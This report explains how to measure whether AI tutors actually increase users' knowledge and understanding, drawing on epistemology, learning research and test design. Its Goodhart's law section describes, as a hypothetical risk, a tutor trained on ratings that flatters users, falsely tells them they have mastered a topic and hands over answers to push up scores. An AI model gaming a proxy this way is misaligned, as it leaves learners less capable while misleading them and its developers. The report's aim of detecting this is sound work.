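# Measuring and rewarding real gains in human knowledge and understanding from AI

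## What knowing and understanding are, and why the easy measures miss them

People now use AI systems as tutors, question-answering assistants and research tools. A developer can design such a system to increase its users' knowledge and understanding, and can train it towards that aim by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it until the scores rise. Both require measuring what users have gained, but the easiest measures (test scores, users' confidence and users' satisfaction) can all rise while users' knowledge stays the same. Work on this problem draws on epistemology (the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge), the psychology of learning, and machine learning.

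### Knowledge

A person knows something when they believe it, the belief is true, and they hold it on good grounds and not by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* gives the example of Steve, who believes that the Yankees are a good baseball team because he likes their pinstriped uniforms. Yolanda believes it because she knows the team's statistics. Both are right, but Steve's reason is so bad that few people would say he knows it. They would still get the same mark on a test that asked only whether the Yankees are good.

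The condition about luck covers people whose reasons look fine but whose beliefs are true by accident. DePaul and Grimm (2007), in *Review Essay on Jonathan Kvanvig's The Value of Knowledge*, imagine a reader who trusts a football reporter, unaware that the reporter makes up his match reports. The reporter writes that the United States beat Italy because the Italian goalkeeper slipped in the mud, and by chance that is what happened. The reader's belief is true and he has no reason to doubt it, but DePaul and Grimm hold that he still doesn't know that the United States scored the winning goal, or understand why. A user is in much the same position when a language model generates a plausible explanation that has no basis but happens to be right.

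It is less clear how much luck is compatible with knowledge. In a well-known puzzle, someone looks at a real barn in a district full of barn façades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge*, many philosophers until recently accepted that this person does not know there is a barn in front of them, because they could easily have been wrong. Yet in one study over 80% of participants said the person does know. The consequence for measurement is fairly modest. One correct answer on a test does not show whether the learner got it from a reliable source, so somebody has to check the AI's accuracy separately.

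### Understanding

Understanding takes more than knowing separate facts. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, discusses a man whose house has burned down. A reliable fire chief tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire, so he knows that it did. But if he cannot see how faulty wiring could start a fire, he does not understand why the house burned down. Grimm notes that science teachers see the same thing every year in students who can recite that force equals mass times acceleration. These students do well on the rote part of a test but badly on the part where they have to apply the law.

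In this report, understanding means grasping how facts depend on one another. People show it by explaining those facts, making predictions from them and applying them in new cases. A car mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the others.

A medical example shows the difference between knowing an answer and understanding it. Suppose that 10 people in every 1,000 have a certain disease, and that a screening test comes back positive for 9 of those 10 and for 99 of the 990 healthy people. Only 9 of the 108 positive results are right, so a person who tests positive has a 1 in 12 chance of having the disease. Anyone can learn "1 in 12" by reading it. Suppose next that the disease is ten times as common and the test works as before. In every 1,000 people, 90 sick people and 90 healthy people will now test positive,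 so the chance is one half. Someone who understands the first answer can see that the chance has to rise, and roughly why, while someone who only knows the first answer will probably say 1 in 12 again.

### Whether understanding is a kind of knowledge

Philosophers of science have mostly taken understanding to be a kind of knowledge. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* describes a view, going back at least to Aristotle, on which a person who knows that an eclipse occurred comes to understand why it occurred by learning its cause. The man with the burned house is a problem for the simplest version of this view, because he does know the cause.

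Jonathan Kvanvig, the best-known opponent, argued in a 2003 book that understanding can exist without knowledge. His example is a reader who works out from a history book why the Comanche, a Native American people, dominated the southern plains. The book is accurate, but most of the other books the reader could have picked up are full of errors. Many epistemologists would say the reader was too lucky to count as knowing. Kvanvig thinks the reader still understands, because understanding requires only true beliefs and a grasp of how they fit together, and the reader has both.

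Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, replies with cases in which luck seems to spoil understanding too. A man drinks drugged coffee and hallucinates his dog bumping into a table and knocking a vase to the floor. At that moment, his real dog is doing exactly that to his real vase. He has the right cause and sees how it produced the effect, but it would be odd to say he understands why the vase fell, because the drug could just as easily have shown him a cat. Suppose a chatbot that is often wrong happens to give a user a correct explanation. On Kvanvig's view the user can come away understanding the subject, while Grimm's view gives a reason to deny it. The user would do equally well on a test under both views, which is another reason to check the source as well as the learner.

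Catherine Elgin raises a different objection. She doubts that understanding requires true beliefs at all. A second-grader may think that human beings descended from apes. That is strictly false, since humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape, but the child has some grasp of evolution and is better off than a child who thinks humans did not evolve. Scientists likewise use the ideal gas law, which no actual gas obeys, to understand how gases behave. Duncan Pritchard replies, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* explains, that a scientist can treat the law as a useful fiction without believing it. That seems right for the scientist but less convincing for the child, who presumably does believe what she says. The disagreement affects marking, because a tutor that gives beginners a good simplification would score badly on a strict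 true-or-false scheme. Whoever writes the test therefore has to decide which simplifications earn credit, and at what level.

Alison Hills argues that understanding requires certain abilities. In her example, a person accepts on somebody's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but may have only a dim sense of how the two claims connect. To understand, she says, they need "cognitive control", which includes the ability to draw further inferences from the connection. Other philosophers, including Kareem Khalifa and Emily Sullivan, reply that ordinary knowledge also involves abilities, so these abilities don't set understanding apart. Testers don't need to settle this dispute, because both sides accept that people who understand something can do things with it, and a test can observe what they can do.

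The dispute matters more for what an AI can pass on by telling. If one traveller tells another that the next train arrives at 4:15, the second traveller knows it at once. Understanding is usually harder to pass on. A teacher can explain fully and correctly how type 2 diabetes works to a class that still does not understand it. Hills thinks we should expect this if understanding is a skill, because people cannot pass on skills by describing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) also covers an opposing example, in which someone arrives late, says "traffic", and seems to convey a full understanding of why they are late. That one word is enough because the listener already knows about roads, cars and rush hour. So telling can convey understanding to someone with the right background, and the same paragraph from an AI may leave one reader understanding and another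 merely informed. Grading the paragraph cannot show which has happened.

### Performance during practice and lasting learning

Testing the reader can also mislead, because a test may measure performance rather than learning. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as the relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that support long-term retention and transfer (using what one has learned on a problem one has not practised). Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or immediately afterwards, and it goes up and down for reasons that may have little to do with learning.

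Their review begins with experiments in which learning did not show in performance. In 1930 Tolman and Honzik put three groups of rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and one found it only from day 11. Until then, the third group made as many errors as the rats that never found food. Once the food appeared, their errors dropped almost immediately to about the level of the group that had always found it, which showed that they had been learning the maze during the first ten days. In 1929 Krueger had people keep studying a list of words after they could already recall every one. Their practice scores could not rise any further, but when he tested them up to 28 days later, they remembered more than people who had stopped at a perfect score.

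The opposite also happens, and it is the greater worry for AI. Practising one thing in a block usually improves performance in the short run, but spreading the practice out usually does more for long-term learning. In Baddeley and Longman's study of British postal workers learning to type new postcodes, the workers whose practice was more spread out learned the keystrokes more effectively. Soderstrom and Bjork even say that the conditions that produce the most errors during practice often produce the most learning.

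Mazes, word lists and postcodes are too different from a conversation with an AI for effect sizes to carry over, but the reasoning still applies. An AI that answers questions on demand can raise a person's performance much more than any practice schedule can, even when the person contributes almost nothing. We therefore need separate terms for what a tester might record. Aided performance is how well a person does while the AI is available. An unaided test is one taken without the AI or its earlier output, and a delayed test is one taken days or longer after the learning session.

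### Why fluent text feels understood

Learners are poor judges of how much they have retained. Bjork (1999) warns that people can be fooled by their own performance during training, because rapid improvement feels like learning. Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2012) argue more broadly that people often have a faulty mental model of how they learn and remember, which leads them to misjudge and mismanage their learning.

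Readers can make a similar mistake with fluent text. In a well-written explanation, each sentence seems to follow from the one before, and nothing forces the reader to stop and work something out. Readers can easily mistake this ease of reading for understanding of the subject. Grimm's 2011 article uses an old dialogue by Lewis Carroll in which Achilles tries to get the Tortoise to accept the conclusion of a simple argument. The Tortoise grants every step Achilles proposes but still does not see why the conclusion follows. A reader can accept every step of an AI's explanation in the same way, without seeing why its conclusion follows.

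People often feel that they understand something when they don't. In one of Grimm's examples, someone finds a warm refrigerator with its cord unplugged and thinks that explains it, when in fact a short circuit had broken it and somebody pulled the plug for fear of fire. For centuries people felt that they understood melancholy as an effect of black bile. Grimm suggests that a person may be able to tell from the inside that a picture of the world makes sense to them, which he calls subjective understanding, but not that the picture is accurate. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, holds that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Linda Zagzebski claimed that understanding is transparent, meaning that nobody can understand something without understanding that they understand it. Even if that is true, a developer can't simply ask users whether they understood and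 believe the answers, because users can feel that they understood when they didn't.

Felt understanding is a person's sense or report of how well they understand something. When it exceeds what they can show without help, they have an illusion of understanding. Psychologists have studied this illusion with objects such as helicopters and bicycles.

### What happens when an easy measure becomes the target

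A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what we care about. Test scores, confidence and satisfaction are all proxies for what a person has learned, and fairly good ones in ordinary teaching. The difficulty starts when one of them becomes a reward, the number that training pushes an AI system to increase. The invented screening problem illustrates how each could rise by itself.

Suppose a multiple-choice test on screening asks only about rare diseases, so the correct answer is nearly always low. A tutor could teach its users to ignore the details and pick the lowest option, and their scores would jump. They would know nothing more about screening and would get questions about common diseases wrong. Their scores would also jump if they could keep the tutor open during the test, since it could supply the answers.

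Confidence is even easier to raise, because the user's answers don't have to change. The tutor can end every session by congratulating the user on mastering the topic, and it can leave out any problem the user might fail.

A tutor can raise satisfaction by giving the answer straight away, in a warm tone, and skipping the part where the user tries and gets it wrong. Most people would be glad of that. This fits with research on practice, where Soderstrom and Bjork report that learners can come to prefer poorer conditions of learning over better ones because they are misled by how well they are doing at the time. Training a tutor on users' ratings would, in effect, reward it for offering the poorer conditions.

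The general pattern goes by the name of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. In the form that matters here, a proxy becomes less reliable once somebody optimises it. A little notation shows why. Write a user's rating as

S = K + B

where K is the part of the rating that comes from a real gain in knowledge and B is the part that comes from everything else, such as speed, tone and flattery. Among human tutors with much the same manner, B hardly varies. The tutors with the highest ratings are then mostly the ones who teach best, and S is a decent guide to K.

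Training removes the condition that made S a decent guide. The procedure tries out many behaviours and strengthens those that raise S, whichever term the increase comes from. Suppose that walking a user through a hard step raises K by 2 points but lowers B by 3 because the user gets frustrated, while handing over the answer adds nothing to K and 1 point to B. (These numbers are invented as well.) The hard step changes the rating by −1 and the handover changes it by +1, so training favours the handover. Over thousands of sessions, without anyone intending it, S climbs while K stays flat, or falls if the handovers crowd out teaching that would otherwise have taken place.

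If a study shows that ratings track learning among ordinary tutors, that finding may not hold for a system trained on the ratings. Even a better measure, such as a delayed, unaided test on a new problem, is still a proxy. Scores on such a test are much harder to raise without teaching anyone anything, but training a system on them would push it towards whatever gaps the test has.

### An invented comparison of two tools

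An invented study shows how far the measures can diverge within one set of results. Two hundred adults learn to interpret a medical screening result like the one worked through above, half with an AI tutor and half with web search. Each test has one problem, so the percentage of correct answers in each group of 100 equals the number of people who answered correctly. Everyone takes a test before starting, a second with their tool available, and a third a week later, on a new problem and without help. In the third test they also rate their confidence that their answer is right, from 0 to 100%.

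| Invented results | AI tutor (100 people) | Web search (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 40% | 40% |
| Right with the tool at hand | 90% | 60% |
| Right a week later, unaided, on a new problem | 64% | 58% |
| Average stated confidence a week later | 85% | 62% |

On a test taken a week later without the tools, the people who used the tutor score close to the people who searched the web. The web searchers have a fairly accurate idea of how well they are doing, but the tutor users are much more confident in their answers than they should be. A developer who looked only at the test taken with the tools would conclude that the tutor is far better than web search, and the users' confidence would seem to support that conclusion.

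## Designing a test of what a person can do without the AI

A week after the session in the invented study, the participants solve one new problem without their tools. The test's designer had to make five decisions that affect what a score of 64% means: what kind of question to set, whether to allow help, how long to wait before testing, how unfamiliar to make the problem and how to mark the answers.

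### Turning understanding into tasks

A test of understanding has to make people explain what they know, apply it and use it to make predictions. The table lists six tasks, each with a question about the screening test from the worked example. In that example, 10 people in 1,000 have the disease, and the screening test is positive for 9 of them and for 99 of the 990 healthy people.

| Task | Question | A good answer |
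|---|---|---|
| Recall | What is the chance that a person who tests positive has the disease? | 1 in 12. |
| Explain why | The test finds 9 out of 10 sick people. Why are most of its positive results wrong? | There are so many healthy people that the tenth of them who test positive (99) far outnumber the 9 sick people who do. |
| Predict what changes if a condition changes | A new version gives a false alarm for 1 healthy person in 100, down from 1 in 10. What happens to the chance? | It rises to nearly a half, because only about 10 healthy people now test positive, against 9 sick people. |
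| Find an error | A leaflet reads: "The test detects 90% of cases, so a positive result means a 90% chance of disease." What is wrong? | The share of sick people who test positive is a different number from the share of positive people who are sick. |
| Solve an unseen case | In 1,000 people, 50 have another disease. A test is positive for 40 of them and for 160 healthy people. What is the chance that a positive result is right? | 1 in 5, because 40 of the 200 positive results are right. |
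| Say where the idea stops applying | A doctor gives the original test only to patients with symptoms. Is the chance still 1 in 12? | No. These patients were more likely to have the disease before they took the test. |

No single task proves understanding. Someone who has just read an AI's explanation can often repeat it, so asking them to explain why may only test recall. Prediction is harder to fake because a tutor can't have covered every condition a tester might change. Anyone could guess the yes-or-no answer to the question about patients with symptoms, so the tester should grade the reason.

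The problem in the invented study belongs in the "unseen case" row. It doesn't test whether participants would spot the mistake in the leaflet, which is arguably the skill they are most likely to need.

### With or without the AI

A person's score on a test taken with an AI can rise because of the tool alone, so it is useful to test them without it too. Such a test can seem artificial, because most people who learn with an AI will still have one afterwards, just as accountants have spreadsheets at work. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Bastani and colleagues in which students solved maths problems better while they had GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, but did worse than a control group when they later worked alone. Judging the students only by their work with GPT-4 would have wrongly ranked them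 above the control group in mathematical ability.

Some philosophers would object to the word "alone". Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that a tool can be part of a person's mind. Their first example is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about 300 milliseconds to turn a shape with a button, including the time to choose the button, and about 1,000 to turn it in their imagination. They often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, as well as to put it in place. If a brain implant did the turning, most people would call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently merely because it is outside the skull.

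Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to visit a museum and remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Otto's notebook does for him what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers say that he also had the belief before he looked it up. By the same reasoning, testing a habitual AI user without the AI would be like testing Inga after removing part of her memory.

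How well the argument applies to AI depends on what makes Otto's case convincing. Otto almost always consults his notebook when it is relevant, can get at it easily, and automatically believes what he reads there. He also wrote the address down because he had accepted it at the time. Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would probably fail several of these conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. A person who consults an AI assistant on their phone about everything comes much closer to meeting them than most people could in 1998. The user can't have already accepted an answer that the AI has just generated, but Clark and Chalmers doubt that belief requires this. Automatic belief is a bigger problem, because users meet that condition only if they accept the AI's answers without checking, which is a bad habit when the AI is sometimes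 wrong.

A tester can accept the whole argument and still want an unaided test, because people need some understanding of their own to supervise the tool. A user who doesn't know why 90% is the wrong answer to the screening problem won't notice when the AI gives it. Clark and Chalmers argue that an occasional disconnection does no harm to Otto's belief, since Inga's memory also fails her when she is asleep or drunk, but they grant that the set of resources people carry in their brains and bodies is "of interest in its own right". Aided and unaided ability are different and both worth having. Testers should report them separately, because an average would hide a case like Bastani's, where one rose and the other fell.

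In the invented study, the tutor's users score 26 points lower without the tool than with it. But the unaided test came a week later and used a different problem, so the tutor's contribution to the aided score may not be 26 points. To separate the loss of the tool from ordinary forgetting, the testers would need another test, either unaided on the first day or aided a week later.

Test designers also have to decide which other tools to allow. A calculator is probably fine here, since the skill is knowing which numbers to divide. A chatbot should not be allowed, but people who take the test at home can easily open one in another browser window.

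### Straight away or later

Delaying a test can change which way of teaching looks better. *Transfer*, a review written for biology teachers, describes a roughly five-month experiment in 54 middle-school maths classrooms. Some students practised one type of problem at a time, and others had worksheets that mixed the types. A month after the practice ended, they all took a surprise test with new problems of the same types. The students who had mixed practice got 61% right and the others 38%. Mixed practice usually lowers performance during the practice itself, so a tester who looked only at the worksheets could easily have preferred the worse method. The surprise mattered too, because students who know about a test can revise for it.

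Immediate tests are still useful because they are quick, and participants haven't had time to drop out or learn the subject somewhere else. A developer with twenty versions of a tutor can't wait a month to compare each one. A sensible compromise is to use immediate, unaided tests to discard the weakest versions and delayed tests to decide whether the rest teach anything that lasts. The right delay depends on what the knowledge is for. A patient with an appointment tomorrow needs to remember how to read a screening result for a day, while a medical student needs to remember it for years.

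An immediate test can also bias the results of a later one. Recalling something strengthens the memory of it, as *Transfer* explains, so people tested on the first day will probably do better a week later than ordinary users, who are never tested. Testers can measure this effect by giving the first test to only a randomly chosen half of the participants.

Studies of AI tutors rarely include a delayed test. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of tutors built on large language models. Of these, 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, for instance by rating the tutor's replies. Only 10 measured learning in real people, and only one of those tested transfer or delayed retention. Some of the studies dealt with components of a tutor and did not claim to show that anyone learned. But of the 34 that reported a result for the learner or the task,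 24 did not measure learning directly.

### How different the new problem should be

Psychologists have argued for a century about whether people can apply what they learn to situations quite unlike the one they learned it in. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blame the lack of progress on researchers who compared results from very different kinds of experiment. They propose nine dimensions for describing a test of transfer. Three describe what the person carries over, such as the kind of skill and how much they have to remember, and six describe how far the new situation is from the old one. The table applies these six to someone who learned about screening by typing to an AI tutor at home.

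| What changes | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A test for another disease | A bank's fraud alarm |
| Place | The same desk | A hospital |
| Time | The same afternoon | The following year |
| Purpose | An exercise | A decision about whether to have a biopsy |
| Company | Alone | In discussion with the family |
| Form | Written numbers | A doctor's spoken explanation |

A problem can be near in some of these respects and far in others. Suppose that 10 of a bank's 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and that its alarm flags 8 of them along with 200 honest payments. Only 8 of the 208 flagged payments, or 1 in 26, are fraudulent. The reasoning is the same as for the disease, but the wording doesn't suggest medicine. If the learner solves it at the same desk on the same afternoon, the problem is far in subject and near in everything else.

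According to *Transfer*, to solve it a person has to recognise that something they learned earlier is relevant, recall it, and apply it. A wrong answer doesn't show which step failed, so the tester can tell people who fail that the screening problem is relevant and let them try again. Those who now succeed knew the method but hadn't seen that it applied. Failing to see this is still a limitation, because nobody will give them the hint at the bank.

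Far transfer may be too rare to be worth testing for. Detterman (1993) argues that people do not regularly apply what they learn in one situation to another. If Detterman is right, nearly everyone will fail the bank problem whichever tool they used, and the result won't distinguish a good tutor from a bad one. According to *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, others hold that transfer is everywhere for those who know where to look.

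Experiments on transfer have had mixed results. *Transfer* describes one in which Butler got students to apply what they had learned about bats' wings to aircraft design. In another, Wooldridge and colleagues failed to get students to transfer between two ideas from the same section of a textbook chapter on evolution. Two ideas on the same topic can evidently be far apart for a learner, so test writers shouldn't judge distance by topic alone. Barnett and Ceci conclude that there is substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, that researchers have not tested many of the important conditions, and that it is a mistake to look for one figure for far transfer in general. This is a reason for tests of a tutor to include both near and far problems, report their results separately, and state which conditions changed. Near problems are more likely to detect a difference between two tools,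 while far problems give a better idea of whether the difference matters outside the study.

### Wrong answers that reveal a misconception

Multiple-choice questions are quick to mark and the same for everyone, but an ordinary one reveals little about the people who get it wrong. A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test in which each wrong option matches a mistake that learners are known to make. Wind and Gale (2015) call such questions "misconceptions distractor-driven", where a distractor is a wrong option.

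The Force Concept Inventory, a test of basic ideas about force and motion, is the best-known example. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) links the test's wrong options to 28 common misconceptions. In one question, students compare the forces that a large truck and a small car exert on each other when they collide. The forces are equal. Students who answer that the truck exerts the greater force probably believe that heavier objects always push harder. Those who answer that neither exerts a force and the car simply gets in the way seem to believe that obstacles don't exert forces.

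The screening problem could have an inventory question of its own, with 1 in 12 (about 8%) as the right answer and these wrong options:

- 90%, for people who confuse the share of sick people who test positive with the share of positive people who are sick.
- 11%, for people who work out how many of the 1,000 test positive and stop there.
- 1%, for people who ignore the result and give the chance of having the disease before the test.

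Suppose most of a tutor's users choose 90% before the session and 1% after it. Their scores have not changed, but a developer who looks at their answers could see that the tutor has replaced one mistake with another, perhaps by talking too much about how rare the disease is, and could try to correct it.

On a multiple-choice test, a right answer is weaker evidence of what a student understands than a wrong answer. Swackhamer interviewed 20 students about their choices and found that those who had the relevant concept rarely chose a wrong option, but that students fairly often chose the right option for a wrong reason. Hestenes and colleagues therefore treat a score as an upper limit on a student's understanding, except perhaps above 80%. One of their questions failed because a student who thinks the strongest force wins would still choose the correct option. Reading ability also affected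 students' answers. Of 16 physics graduate students whom Hestenes interviewed, 10 had moderate or severe difficulty understanding English text, and the team dropped two questions that people misread more often than not.

Good inventories take a lot of work because someone has to interview learners to find out what mistakes they make. That is feasible for mechanics or medical screening, but not for everything people ask an AI about. Where there is no syllabus, testers may have to generate questions from the user's own work.

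Inventories also lose their value once learners have seen the answers. Hestenes and colleagues warn that students can memorise the answers, but that the reasoning behind them is what matters. According to PhysPort's *Force Concept Inventory (FCI)*, only high school and college teachers may download the test. That restriction is unlikely to keep the test from an AI tutor, because the 1992 article printed the whole inventory and a language model may well have been trained on it. Testers of AI tutors therefore need new questions, and developers who train a tutor on learners' results have a similar reason to hide the post-test from it.

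### How hard each question is

Fresh questions bring a problem of their own. If the questions after the session happen to be easier than the ones before it, scores will rise even if nobody learns anything. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that test designers use, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each question separately from the ability of each person. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a person answers a question correctly is

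P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is its discrimination, which means how sharply it separates people just above that difficulty from people just below it. Ability and difficulty share one scale, usually with 0 as the average ability. When a person's ability equals the difficulty of the question, the probability is exactly one half.

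A somewhat hard screening question might have b = 0.5 and a = 2. For a person whose ability is 1, a(θ − b) is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and P = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), which is about 0.73. A person of average ability (θ = 0) would have a probability of about 0.27. If the question had a discrimination of only 0.5, the two probabilities would be 0.56 and 0.44, and the answer would be very weak evidence of who was abler. The failed question in the Force Concept Inventory was of this kind, and Hestenes and colleagues called it a weak discriminator.

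Once testers have estimated a and b for a large set of questions, they can give people different questions before and after the session and still compare their abilities on one scale. The estimates usually need hundreds of answers to each question, so the method suits a company with many users better than a study with one problem per test. The model also assumes that all the questions measure a single ability, and it makes no allowance for guessing, although a person who guesses among five options will be right a fifth of the time. It treats every wrong answer alike, so it discards the information about misconceptions that an inventory collects.

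θ may not measure understanding. If all the questions reward a memorised rule, the people with the highest θ will be the ones who memorised it best. Testers have to write questions that require understanding.

### Marking explanations

Open questions reveal reasoning that a multiple-choice test leaves out, but they take much longer to mark, and two markers may disagree. Testers reduce the disagreement with a rubric, a list of the points an answer must contain and the marks for each. If the question is why most positive results are wrong, a simple rubric might give one mark for stating that healthy people greatly outnumber sick people, and another for stating that false alarms among the healthy therefore outnumber the true positives.

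One invented answer reads, "No diagnostic tool is perfect, and results should always be interpreted in the context of the wider clinical picture." Another, also invented, reads, "theres way more healthy people so even if it only messes up on some of them thats still more than all the sick ones." The second answer gets both marks, while the first reads well but gets none because it would be equally true of any test.

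A hurried marker could easily give the first answer a higher mark, and so could a language model. Language models learn from text in which good writing and good reasoning often go together, and developers tune them on the preferences of people who like polished answers. This could be especially damaging in a study of AI tutors, because people who spend an hour with a tutor may pick up its phrases, and a grader built on a similar model may then give them marks for sounding like it. The tutor group would appear to have learned more than the web searchers even if both understood equally well.

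There is reason to check such graders before relying on them. Adak and colleagues report that language models judging tutoring do not match human labels on every dimension. Marking a learner's answer against a short rubric may well be easier than judging a tutor, but a tester can still plant answers like the two above and see whether the grader overrates the polished one. It also helps to have the grader decide on each mark separately and quote the words that earned it, since style can more easily sway an overall impression.

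Human markers should then check a random sample from each group without knowing which tool a person used, whether the answer came before or after the session, or what mark the model gave. Two people should mark some of the same answers independently, because a human mark is a poor standard if humans disagree about it. Raw agreement can make markers look more consistent than they are, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two markers each pass 60 of 100 answers and agree on 84. If each had passed 60 at random, they would have agreed on about 52 (36 passes and 16 fails). Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement above chance that they achieved, which here is 32 out of 48, or 0.67. If the language model disagrees with the humans more often in the tutor's group than in the other, nobody should use its marks to compare the two groups.

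### Turning scores into a gain

The two groups in the invented study began level, at 40%. Groups often don't, and then raw improvements are hard to compare, because a group that starts at 80% cannot improve by 30 points. Normalised gain divides the improvement by the largest improvement that was possible:

g = (post − pre) / (1 − pre)

On the unaided test a week later, the tutor's users show a gain of (0.64 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.40, and the web searchers show a gain of 0.18 / 0.60 = 0.30. In each group 60 people were wrong beforehand, and the number with the right answer rose by 24 among the tutor's users and by 18 among the web searchers. If the testers had used scores from tests taken with the tools, the gains would have been 0.83 and 0.33, and the tutor would have looked two and a half times as good as web search.

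The measure became popular through physics teaching. In *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods*, Hake collected results from 62 introductory mechanics courses with 6,542 students, who had taken the Force Concept Inventory or a similar, older test before and after the course. The 14 courses that relied mainly on lectures had an average normalised gain of 0.23. The 48 in which students worked on problems actively and got immediate feedback averaged 0.48. Hake argued that normalised gain was a fair way to compare such different courses because it had almost no correlation with the pre-test score (+0.02). Courses with higher pre-test scores tended to have higher final scores (+0.55) but smaller raw improvements (−0.49).

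A few years earlier, Hestenes and colleagues had thought instead that only the final score mattered for judging effective teaching, since students who began with low scores could end up as high as anyone else. Their own results are a good argument against comparing only final scores, which would have missed a difference between two physics courses at Arizona State University. Both finished with an average of 63%. One had started at 52%, so its gain was 0.23. The other, for less prepared students, had started at 34%, so its gain was 0.44.

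Hake's averages are weaker evidence for active teaching than they look. He got most of his data by asking other teachers for it in talks and emails, and he acknowledged that this favoured outstanding courses, because teachers seldom publish or pass on low gains. He also didn't assign students to courses at random. The low correlation with pre-test scores comes from those same courses and may not hold for people learning from an AI.

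Normalised gain is unreliable when people start near the maximum score. On a 20-question test, someone who goes from 19 right to 20 has a gain of 1, the highest possible, while someone who goes from 10 to 15 has a gain of 0.5. If the first person slips from 19 to 18, perhaps through a careless mistake, the gain is −1. The formula divides by zero for anyone who had everything right beforehand. The best remedy is to use harder questions, since people who already score 95% have little room to show that they have learned more.

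Equal falls in score can also produce very different gains. A person who drops from 10 right answers to 8 has a gain of −0.2, while a person who drops from 19 to 17 has a gain of −2. Gains cannot exceed 1 but have no matching lower limit, so a few people who started high and slipped can sharply lower a whole group's average. One fix is to divide any fall by the pre-test score, which changes these two results to −0.2 and about −0.11.

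Hake avoided most of these problems by calculating the gain from class averages, but averages don't show how many people got worse. In the tutor's group, the rise from 40 right answers to 64 could mean that 24 people learned the method and nobody lost it. It could also mean that 34 learned it and 10 who had been right beforehand were now wrong. The gain is 0.40 in both cases. Testers should therefore report how many people went from right to wrong, since the tutor may have talked some of them out of a correct answer.

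## Finding out how much of the gain the AI caused

In the invented study, the tutor's users went from 40% to 64% correct in a week. The tutor didn't cause all of that rise. The web searchers improved by 18 points without it, and people often do better on a second test because they have already taken a first. To find out how much the tutor contributed, the testers have to compare its users with similar people who did something else.

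### Random assignment and the comparison group

In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides who gets the tool. If the 200 adults had chosen for themselves, the most motivated might have picked the tutor, and they would have learned more than the others whichever tool they used. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure.

Researchers in schools often assign whole classes to trial groups, rather than individual pupils, because a teacher can't easily run two kinds of lesson in one room. Pupils in the same class share a teacher, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. A trial with 1,000 pupils in 40 classes is therefore much less precise than one that assigns 1,000 pupils individually.

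The result also depends on what the other group does. The invented tutor beats web search by 6 points. Suppose people reach 42% with no help, 60% with ordinary practice software, and 70% after an hour with a good teacher. The tutor is then 22 points better than no help, 4 points better than the software and 6 points worse than the teacher. No help is the easiest alternative to show a gain against, since the comparison may show only that studying is better than not studying. For most purposes the best comparison is whatever the users would otherwise have done, which for many adults is a web search.

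### How precise the result is

Two groups that learned equally well can still get different scores by chance. With 100 people in each group and one problem each, the standard error of the difference (a measure of how much it would vary from one study to the next) is

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 100 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 100) ≈ 0.069

or about 7 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, here roughly 13 points. The true difference could plausibly be anything from 7 points in favour of web search to 19 points in favour of the tutor, so the invented study doesn't show that the tutor is better.

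Researchers usually plan a trial to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. To detect a true difference between 58% and 64%, the number of people needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.64 × 0.36 + 0.58 × 0.42) / 0.06² ≈ 1,030

With 100 people in each group, the chance of detecting the true difference is only about 14%. Small trials that do find a clear effect also tend to overestimate it. The invented study could have found a clear advantage only if the tutor's users had happened to finish more than 13 points ahead, over twice the true difference. Giving each person ten or twenty problems would help, because luck on any one problem would matter less.

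Trials use different tests, so researchers often convert their results to effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. For one right-or-wrong problem that 58% of people solve, the standard deviation is √(0.58 × 0.42) ≈ 0.49, so a 6-percentage-point difference is an effect of about 0.12. An effect of 0.25 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a median effect of 0.10 across 747 trials of educational programmes, and an average of 0.29 for structured tutoring by people.

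### People who never open the tool

A fair comparison includes everyone who was assigned a tool, even people who never use it. Suppose that 20 of the 100 people assigned to the invented tutor never log in, and that 8 of them solve the problem a week later. The other 80 people then account for 56 of the 64 right answers, so 70% of them solve it. If the testers compare only those 80 with all the web searchers, the tutor's lead doubles to 12 points. That comparison is unfair because it drops the least motivated people from the tutor's group only.

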